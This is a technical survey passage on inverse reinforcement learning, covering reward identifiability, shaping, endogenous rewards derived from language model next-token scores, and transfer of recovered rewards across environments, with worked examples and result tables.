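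Suppose the analyst in the two-state example assumes either that staying has a reward of 0, when its reward in s2 is 1, or that the rewards in each state average 0, when they average 0.5 in s2. GenPQR returns the following rewards under these two assumptions.

| State and action | True reward | Staying assumed to pay 0 | Average assumed to be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| s1, move | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
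| s2, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| s2, move | 0 | −2 | −0.625 |

All three rewards produce the same choice probabilities. They also rank policies the same way as long as the dynamics and discount factor don't change, because they differ only by shaping. But the recovered reward moves the reward for staying in s2 to the step that leads there, and adds a penalty for leaving. If someone swaps the controls in s1, as before, an agent with this reward presses "move" forever, collecting 1 at each step under the recovered reward and 0 under the true one. The reward that averages to 0 is also wrong in every row, but it still sends the agent to s2.

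The harm from an error in g depends on how the error varies between states. If g is too high by the same amount everywhere, all recovered rewards are too high by that amount, which changes no decision in an endless task. If the error varies but is never larger than e, the equation for V implies that the recovered reward can be off by up to e(1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 19e at γ = 0.9. For the airlines, a small cost of staying out of a market would do little harm if it were the same everywhere. If staying out of some markets meant losing passengers on connecting flights, the error would spread to the estimated rewards for other decisions.

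Geng and colleagues tested DeepPQR with a wrong anchor. They generated data from a reward that depended almost entirely on the state, picked an action at random and ran DeepPQR on the assumption that this action's reward was zero. DeepPQR became less accurate than the version of AIRL that assumes state-only rewards. That version had done worse than DeepPQR in the original test, but its assumption closely matched the reward used here.

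The discount factor and the temperature are also assumptions. DeepPQR, run with γ = 0.9, became less accurate when the expert's true discount factor was 0.5 or 0. When it was 0, treating the estimated Q-values as rewards worked better. A wrong temperature is less serious than the error figures suggest, because with an anchor reward of zero it only multiplies the whole reward by a constant. An analyst who assumes τ = 1 when it is really 0.1 gets a reward ten times too large, with a large squared error but the same ranking of policies. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that choices alone can't determine the temperature, so the size of the recovered reward has no meaning without outside information about its scale.

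## Language models whose next-token scores are read as values

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is a classifier. The text so far is the state, and the token the writer chose next is the action. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training such a model therefore completes the first step of CSI, using far more decisions than Klein or Piot recorded.

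Developers usually train a separate reward model on human comparisons of responses, then optimise the language model against it. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the separate model is unnecessary because one can compute a reward from the language model's own next-token scores. They call this reward the endogenous reward.

### A reward for each token

Li, Xu and colleagues treat the author of the text as a softmax expert and the model's scores f(s, a) as that expert's Q-values. With temperature α, the soft value of a text is V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(f(s, b)/α). The inverse Bellman step then gives

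r̂(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π̂(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′),

where π̂ is the language model's policy and s′ is the text s with the token a added. There is no discount. CSI needed recorded transitions and a regression because it didn't know where actions lead. Here the next state is always the old text plus one token, so the formula gives an exact reward for any token, including those no author chose.

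Rafailov and colleagues had already proved in *From r to Q* (2024) that the one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal Q-functions holds when a model generates text token by token. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025), Blondel, Sander and colleagues derived a similar correspondence between next-token predictors and models that score whole sequences.

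Li, Xu and colleagues also prove that next-token training solves an offline inverse reinforcement learning problem. That problem looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations' total reward as large as possible compared with the soft value of their prompts. For one demonstration with H tokens, the objective is

Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) − V(s_1).

Replacing each reward by Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_{h+1}), and setting the value after the last token to zero, turns this into

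Σ_h [Q(s_h, a_h) − V(s_h)],

which is α times the log-probability of the demonstration. Next-token training maximises the same quantity, so the trained scores are a solution.

The model's scores are only one of many possible sets, because the overall level of the scores in each state can still be chosen freely. The proof shows that the endogenous reward fits the text as well as possible, but log π̂ alone does too.

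### The total for a finished response

Adding up the token rewards of a response τ cancels every intermediate value:

Σ_h r̂(s_h, a_h) = α log π̂(τ | s_1) + V(s_1).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two responses to the same prompt. The response with the higher total reward is therefore the one to which the model assigns the higher probability.

Suppose a prompt asks for two plus two, and the model answers "four" or "five" and then adds a full stop or an exclamation mark. With α = 1, the scores are 2 for "four" and 0 for "five". The full stop scores 3 and the exclamation mark 1 after "four", and 1 and −1 after "five". In the last row of the table, both scores after "five" are 2 higher, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

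| Response | Reward for the number | Reward for the full stop | Total | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "four." | −1.127 | 3 | 1.873 | −0.254 |
| "five." | −1.127 | 1 | −0.127 | −2.254 |
| "five.", later scores raised by 2 | −3.127 | 3 | −0.127 | −2.254 |

Each total exceeds the log-probability by 2.127, the soft value of the prompt. But in the first two rows the right and wrong numbers have the same reward, and the wrong answer loses two points at the full stop, while in the last row it loses them at the number. We can't determine from the classifier's predictions which placement is correct. In a real model, the network's shared weights limit how much these levels can vary, but the training objective does not require them to be right.

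With discounting, the total also depends on the levels of the scores. If the second token has half weight, "four." has a discounted total of 0.373. Lowering both scores after "five" by 4 would raise the discounted total of "five." to 1.373, so the wrong answer would rank above "four." with no change in any probability. In general, weighting token h by γ^(h−1) adds a term that contains (1−γ) times the soft values of the later states. A discounted ranking can therefore differ from a likelihood ranking, but part of the difference comes from the score levels, which next-token prediction does not determine.

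### What the guarantees assume

Li, Xu and colleagues use the sum to bound the error in preference probabilities. They assume that the expert is a softmax expert for the true reward and that the probability of people preferring one response to another depends on the difference in total reward. Let ε_π be the largest error in log π̂ over all texts and tokens. The preference probabilities under the endogenous reward are within αHε_π/2 of the true ones. For a response of H = 1,000 tokens with α = 1, the bound is informative only if ε_π is below 0.002, which means the model must get the probability of every token in every text right to within about 0.2%.

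The assumption about the expert matters even more. Applied to the true reward, the same sum implies that the expert is always more likely to write the better of two responses, so ranking by likelihood is correct for such an expert. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal demonstrations among the conditions of the result. Text from the web meets this condition only where its writers usually give good answers.

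A second theorem compares the language model with a policy that maximises the endogenous reward. If the true reward of each token lies between 0 and 1, the language model falls short of the expert by at most about 0.7H(H+1)ε_π, and the optimised policy by at most 2αHε_π. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning stops errors from compounding as they do in imitation.

The following calculation of the optimised policy is ours. If the training objective includes the softmax expert's entropy bonus, the language model is already optimal for r̂, so training leaves it unchanged. If the true value also includes the bonus, the language model's shortfall is α times the average of log π̂(τ) − log π_E(τ) over its own responses. This is at most αHε_π, which is already linear in the length. The theorem leaves the bonus out, so the optimised policy gives the single most likely response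 to each prompt.

In practice, a penalty usually keeps the trained model close to the original. With a penalty coefficient β and no discounting, the optimal model raises the original probability of each response to the power 1 + α/β and rescales. At α = 1 and β = 0.01 the power is 101, so a response that was 10% more likely than another becomes about 15,000 times as likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds this sharpening across rewards that come from the model itself. Sharpening helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and otherwise reinforces errors.

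Li, Xu and colleagues warn that a model might reward itself for false or harmful statements that fit its learned patterns, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or rules. They also point out that repeating the procedure gains nothing, because the improved policy is already optimal for its own reward.

### Ranking responses

In their experiments, Li, Xu and colleagues gave earlier tokens more weight because they considered that these influence everything after them, so the ranking isn't by plain likelihood. On RM-Bench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03 at the 50th token, then stays there. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens have about as much combined weight as the other 451.

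They compared the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, with methods that prompt the same model for a verdict and with reward models trained on preferences. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of these approaches.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
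| Asking whether a response is good | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Asking which response is better | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork 8B, trained on preferences | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron 340B, trained on preferences | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any preference data, which is impressive, but its advantage comes from chat. In maths and code, where a fluent response can easily be wrong, it is only slightly better than chance, and on the hard pairs it is no better. The trained models aren't much better there either.

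On Multifaceted-Bench, which contains many users' individual preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3% accuracy, against 56.9% for the best method that prompts a model for a verdict. Li, Xu and colleagues also tested changing the instructions in the prompt to suit one of four fields. The reward was higher for the preferred academic response in 76.9% of pairs with academic instructions, but in only 32.0% with instructions for literature and art. One model can therefore provide many rewards, because different instructions change which responses it predicts are likely.

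### Training on the endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, using a frozen copy of the same model for the reward. Accuracy rose on all five test sets:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Minerva | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4% | 34.2% |

Each token here counted 5% less than the one before. In a 300-token solution, the last token's weight is about two ten-millionths of the first token's, so the final answer has almost no effect on the reward. The model's improvement must have come from changes in how its solutions begin, or from something unrelated to what the reward measures.

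Other experiments make the second possibility hard to dismiss. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that training the same model with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The review treats the question as open, because other studies attribute the gains to the training algorithm or the model's strength.

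The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard formatting of a conversation, substantially reduces the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Li, Xu and colleagues used that template, so some of their gain could come from the model adapting to the format. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains how even random rewards can help: if a prompt already elicits useful behaviour, some random updates reinforce it. Li, Xu and colleagues compared their trained model only with the untrained one. A control run with random rewards would have shown how much the endogenous reward contributed.

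### Comparing two stages of training

Another weakness of likelihood as a reward is that it favors short responses, since every additional token makes a response less likely. Li, Vu and colleagues address this in *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which derives much the same theory for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses. They prove that without discounting, fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, an existing method that searches for a Q-function instead of a reward. The log-probability is then a shaped version of the reward, so they drop the soft values.

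To remove the preference for short responses, they subtract the log-probability under a half-trained copy of the model:

r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

The total for a response is now the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the final model to its probability under the half-trained model. This still measures likelihood, but it contains information that the final classifier alone does not, because it requires a second classifier. It also changes the objective, because each log-probability is a shaped version of the reward its own model fits. The difference therefore favours whatever has a higher reward under the final model than under the half-trained one.

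Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 examples, then trained them further with this reward. GPT-4o compared the models' responses from before and after the further training on three sets of prompts. The further-trained models won between 55% and 67% of the comparisons. The table gives the results for the AlpacaEval prompts, with ties counted as half a win.

| Reward | LLaMA 8B | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4B |
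|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final minus half-trained log-probability | 60.6% | 57.3% | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| The same total, given only at the end | 57.9% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 65.6% |
| Log-probability with soft values | 58.8% | 55.0% | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| Log-probability alone | 49.8% | 46.6% | 44.5% | 50.6% |

Using plain log-probability as the reward made the models worse than fine-tuning alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the three sets. The row above it uses the endogenous reward's formula and did 8 to 14 points better on them. The theory doesn't predict this difference. From any point in a response, the two rewards' remaining totals differ only by the soft value of the text so far, which leaves the expected training update unchanged. Noise in the updates or details of the training software may be responsible.

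The same reasoning applies to credit for individual tokens. Without discounting, giving the total reward at the end produces the same expected update as rewarding each token, since earlier rewards don't depend on later choices. Token rewards don't change which policy is best, but they reduce the noise, which can matter a great deal, as the results for Mistral suggest. In one example, Li, Vu and colleagues altered a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward because the final model assigned it a lower probability than the half-trained model did. Here, comparing the two models located a mistake as well as scoring the whole response.

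They also varied the discount factor from 0.93 to 1, and all four models did best without discounting. Li, Xu and colleagues used 0.93 and 0.95, although for different tasks.

### Likelihood and correctness

In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the endogenous reward's derivation but object that the reward measures how likely a step is, which may have little to do with whether the step is logically sound. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those that pass a check on how they end, and forms a consensus from the model's scores along them. It then modifies the endogenous reward by adding a potential that penalises departures from the consensus.

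With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 46.2% for the base model, 53.9% after training on the endogenous reward and 65.2% with the new method. On the hardest problems, the figures were 38.5%, 44.1% and 58.1%. A second group has thus found that the endogenous reward improves accuracy, though again on a Qwen model. The new method still reached 58.4% without the added potential, so part of its lead must have another source. This is likely the check on finished solutions, which adds information that the next-token scores don't contain.

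*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* studies a related case, in which developers train a language model on preferences and use its probabilities as the reward. These rewards depended more on superficial token features and generalised worse to new kinds of text than rewards from a separate output layer on the same model.

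## When the recovered reward says more than the policy

A classifier trained on the expert's decisions already predicts what the expert would do. A reward computed from its scores is useful only if it adds something to that prediction, and the clearest test is to change the environment. Cao and colleagues relate this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when conditions change, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mispredict their new behaviour. A reward could predict the new behaviour better, but only if it contains the expert's goal rather than just the expert's choices.

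### CSI's target for a single transition

For one recorded transition, CSI computes r̂ = q(s, a) − γm(s′), where m is the highest score in a state. Like R_C, this target splits into a score gap and potential-based shaping:

r̂(s, a, s′) = [q(s, a) − m(s)] + [m(s) − γm(s′)].

The first bracket, the gap, is zero for the classifier's action and at most zero for every other action. The argument that follows is ours, not Klein's.

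If an agent optimises r̂ as a function of all three arguments, the classifier's policy is optimal under any transition probabilities, and it is the only optimal policy if no scores are tied. If the gap were the whole reward, this policy would collect zero at every step, and no policy could collect more. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding the shaping term does not change which policies are optimal. In this form, the reward therefore gives no more information about how to act than the policy does.

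This is true even if the scores are the expert's true Q-values. In the three-state line with γ = 0.5, suppose someone swaps the controls, so that pressing "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. In s3, pressing right now leads to s2, and r̂ is 2 − 0.5 · 1 = 1.5. Pressing right forever returns 2, while pressing left once and right from then on returns 0.5 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.5, so the agent leaves the only rewarding state and ends up in s1.

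### What averaging over next states adds

The reward CSI recovers does not take the next state as an argument, because the regression averages over the next states in the recordings. Klein describes a reward averaged in this way as perfectly equivalent to the original, which is true for a fixed environment. If the transition probabilities change, the two rewards are no longer equivalent, because the average still reflects the old probabilities.

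Write E_old and E_new for averages over the next state before and after the change. The averaged reward is

R_C(s, a) = [q(s, a) − m(s)] + γ(E_new[m(s′)] − E_old[m(s′)]) + {m(s) − γE_new[m(s′)]}.

The term in braces is shaping for the new environment, so it does not affect the optimal policy. The rest is the gap plus a correction for actions that now lead to states with higher or lower top scores than before. The agent has reason to depart from the classifier's policy only where this correction outweighs the gap.

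The correction is only as good as m, and training the classifier leaves m largely undetermined. The table shows the results on the line with swapped controls.

| Source of the reward | Behaviour with swapped controls |
|---|---|
| Scores of 1 for right and 0 for left | Presses right, ends in s1 |
| The same scores, raised by 100 in s2 | Moves back and forth between s1 and s2 |
| The same scores, raised by 100 in s3 | Presses left, ends in s3 |
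| True Q-values, averaged over the old next states | Presses left, ends in s3 |
| State-only reward (0, 0, 1) | Presses left, ends in s3 |

In the first row, m is 1 everywhere, so the correction vanishes and CSI's reward is 0.5 for pressing right and −0.5 for pressing left, regardless of where the buttons lead. The classifiers behind the next two rows make the same predictions as the first. Only one of them leads to the true goal, and the expert's decisions give no reason to prefer it over the other. The true Q-values work because their levels reflect how close each state is to the reward, and averaging then returns the true reward.

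Regression errors can also make a reward depart from the classifier's policy. This helped in the blocks world, but an analyst can't count on such errors to move the reward towards the expert's goal. Restricting the reward features is a more deliberate way to get the same effect.

### What state-only rewards leave open

A state-only reward can carry over to an agent with different actions. In Klein's example, a reward on one square of a chessboard can train a rook, a queen or a knight to reach that square.

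The restriction also rules out some goals. Klein gives an example with two states and two actions, "stay" and "change". No state-only reward makes always changing the only optimal policy. If one state has the higher reward, an agent that reaches it should stay there, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal. Partly for this reason, Klein lets rewards depend on the action by default.

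Even when the true reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy in one environment may not determine it. Let the rewards on the line be 0 in s1, x in s2 and 1 in s3. The expert's policy of always going right is the only optimal one for any x between −1 and 1. Now suppose that only the effects of the actions in s2 change, so that going right reaches s3 one time in ten and otherwise leads to s1, while going left keeps the agent in s2.

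Staying in s2 forever is worth 2x. Trying for s3 once, then staying in s2 if that fails, is worth 1.45x + 0.1. The agent should therefore stay if x is above 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Reward | Staying in s2 | Trying once, then staying | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | Try for s3 |
| (0, 1/3, 1) | 0.67 | 0.58 | Stay |
| (0, 0.9, 1) | 1.8 | about 1.4 | Stay |

With the first reward, it is best to keep trying after each failure, which is worth about 0.13. The second reward is a rescaled version of the one SCIRL learned on this line in the earlier example. With it, the agent went to s3 when the controls were reliable and would also do so if they were swapped, but here it stays in s2, where the true reward is zero. A state-only reward can thus transfer under one change and fail under another, depending on how much the new environment requires the agent to make trade-offs between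 states.

Watching the expert in the new environment would help narrow down x. If the expert tries for s3, x must be at most 2/11. In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expert's choice shows whether x is above or below 2p/(1 + p). An experimenter who knows that x lies between 0 and 1 could start with p = 1/3, which tests whether x is above or below 0.5, and then choose each later p to halve the remaining interval. Ten such experiments would locate x to within a thousandth.

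Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner may choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to reconstruct the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. They also showed that when the learner is limited to a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to optimal.

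### Identifying the reward from several environments

A softmax expert gives more information, because its choice probabilities yield equations instead of inequalities. Cao and colleagues count what is still missing. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they give only n(k − 1) independent equations. The n missing numbers are the values of the states. On the line, the probabilities give three equations for six unknown rewards.

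Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single environment leaves the same gap when states and actions are continuous.

Cao and colleagues proved that two softmax experts with the same reward, acting in different environments, determine that reward up to an added constant if no shaping term, apart from a constant, has the same effect in both environments. The environments can differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. For the three-state line, solving the equations shows that the ordinary and swapped controls together meet this condition, as do two experts with the ordinary controls and different discount factors.

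*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns the condition into an easily checked matrix calculation and proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The paper also gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment, even when they do not fully identify the reward.

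One environment may be enough to recover a state-only reward. Suppose transitions are deterministic, and call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state. Cao and colleagues proved that a softmax expert's state-only reward is determined up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. On the line, s1 and s2 are both one step from s1, and s1 and s3 are both one step from s2, so the condition holds. It fails if every action in a day state leads to a night state and vice versa. The expert's choices then don't show whether it prefers days or nights, because it never chooses between them.

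Choice probabilities can also show that the reward does not depend only on the state. If an expert prefers moving right by the same odds in every state of the line, no state-only reward fits those odds, for the same reason that none fitted a plain classifier's scores of 1 and 0.

The deterministic expert's moves on the line gave SCIRL only two inequalities constraining the state-only reward. A softmax expert's exact action probabilities would have determined that reward up to a constant.

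### Rewards that only nearly fit

Exact probabilities are never available in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this matters with a two-state example. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state. In the second, one action in one state affects it slightly. Together, the two environments pass the test for identification. Yet both experts are almost optimal under the opposite of the true reward, because their actions barely affect which state comes next. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on this opposite reward steers away from the state that the expert values.

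Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a subspace, a flat set of directions in which the reward can change without changing the expert's behaviour. If the subspaces of two environments point in nearly the same direction, a small error in fitting the experts allows a large error in the reward. All such subspaces share the constant rewards, so the first angle between them is always zero and the second one, θ, is what matters. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then the policy it produces in any environment is within

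ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ/2))

of optimal under the true reward, where c depends on the problem. At an angle of 0.1 radians this guarantee is about 92 times weaker than at 1 radian. For the line with ordinary and swapped controls, θ is about 38 degrees, or 0.67 radians.

They tested the prediction in a windy grid world, learning from two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind made the two environments more different. It also brought the recovered reward closer to the true one and improved its performance in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions shifted round.

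The guarantee is very loose. For a softmax expert, 1/c contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1−γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the temperature. With R and τ both 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. The factor grows as the expert becomes more consistent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain for experts who don't randomise without restricting the rewards or making further assumptions about which of them fit. SCIRL and CSI were designed for such experts.

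With a single expert, their guarantee covers only environments close to the original. Villin and colleagues examined performance further away, using random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 expert trajectories from a set of ten training environments and tested it on 1,000 unseen ones. They used two kinds of training set, one with environments that all differed strongly from one another and one with a mix of similar and dissimilar environments. The table shows the largest shortfall from the best possible value, multiplied by 100.

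| Learner | All environments different | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, learner chooses the environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, all environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| One robust policy, several environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |

In Villin and colleagues' experiments, a reward learned in one environment did worse than a copied policy. This need not contradict the results of Piot and colleagues on random problems, where learned rewards beat a copied policy only when the true reward was sparse or depended only on the state. Villin and colleagues used reward features that included the action, so the reward could encode part of the policy.

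The last row is a control, a single policy trained to imitate experts in several environments. It came close to the best rewards on the first kind of set, so much of the improvement there came from the variety of the demonstrations. On the mixed set, it did no better than the reward learned from one environment, while the reward learned from well-chosen environments had about half the policy's shortfall.

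Villin and colleagues also proved a bound that splits the error in an unseen environment into two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but didn't affect behaviour in any of the training environments. More demonstrations from the same environments can't reduce this second part.

An environment can be informative even if the expert can't succeed in it. In a test with 100 random mazes, their method often chose mazes whose goals were blocked off. A softmax expert wanders at random in these mazes, which reveals that all the reachable squares have the same reward. When the method chose the mazes from the start, the learner did as well with 20 trajectories as it did with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn.

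Estimation errors can also grow when the reward is transferred to a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a reward under new dynamics, a new discount factor or a new temperature. The usual way is to estimate the reward and then optimise it, so any error in the first step passes directly into the second. The alternative solves the Bellman equations of both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of errors in the original environment's equation. A test on a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this analysis.

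Both versions estimate the same reward, which is defined only once the analyst has chosen a normalisation, so solving the equations together cannot correct a wrong choice. The guarantee for the joint method also requires the original recordings to cover the states that the best policy in the new environment will visit, but an expert in the old environment may have had no reason to enter those states.

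### Two replies in defence of SCIRL and CSI

One reply is that neither algorithm was claimed to recover a transferable reward. Their theorems concern only the expert's shortfall under the recovered reward, and a reward that restates the policy meets that standard. Such a reward may also be enough if the environment stays the same, as the policy-comparison theorem of van der Laan and colleagues implies for softmax experts.

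This is a fair reading of the theorems, but Klein had a larger aim. The thesis presents a reward as a way to imitate the expert's goal instead of how the expert reaches it. Klein also warns that an algorithm would be solving a degenerate version of the problem if it could lower its objective by transforming a reward without changing its meaning. Shaping is such a transformation. Without the shaping term, CSI's target for a single transition is only the difference between two of the classifier's scores.

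A reward can also be useful without containing the goal. CSI's success on the highway probably came largely from a planner returning to states the expert had demonstrated. The same can happen on the three-state line. Suppose the expert demonstrates only in s2 and s3, and the recovered reward is 1 for going right in those states and 0 for everything else. A classifier trained on the same data has no basis for choosing an action in s1. For the planner, going right from s1 is worth 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1 and going left first is worth 0.5, so it goes right and returns to the demonstrated states. The reward contains only the expert's recorded choices, but combining it with knowledge of the transitions lets the planner choose an action in a state with no demonstrations.

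This advantage disappears when the meaning of the actions changes. If the left and right controls are swapped, the same planner presses left in s1 to reach s2, then presses right there to collect the reward, which takes it back to s1. It repeats this forever and never reaches s3.
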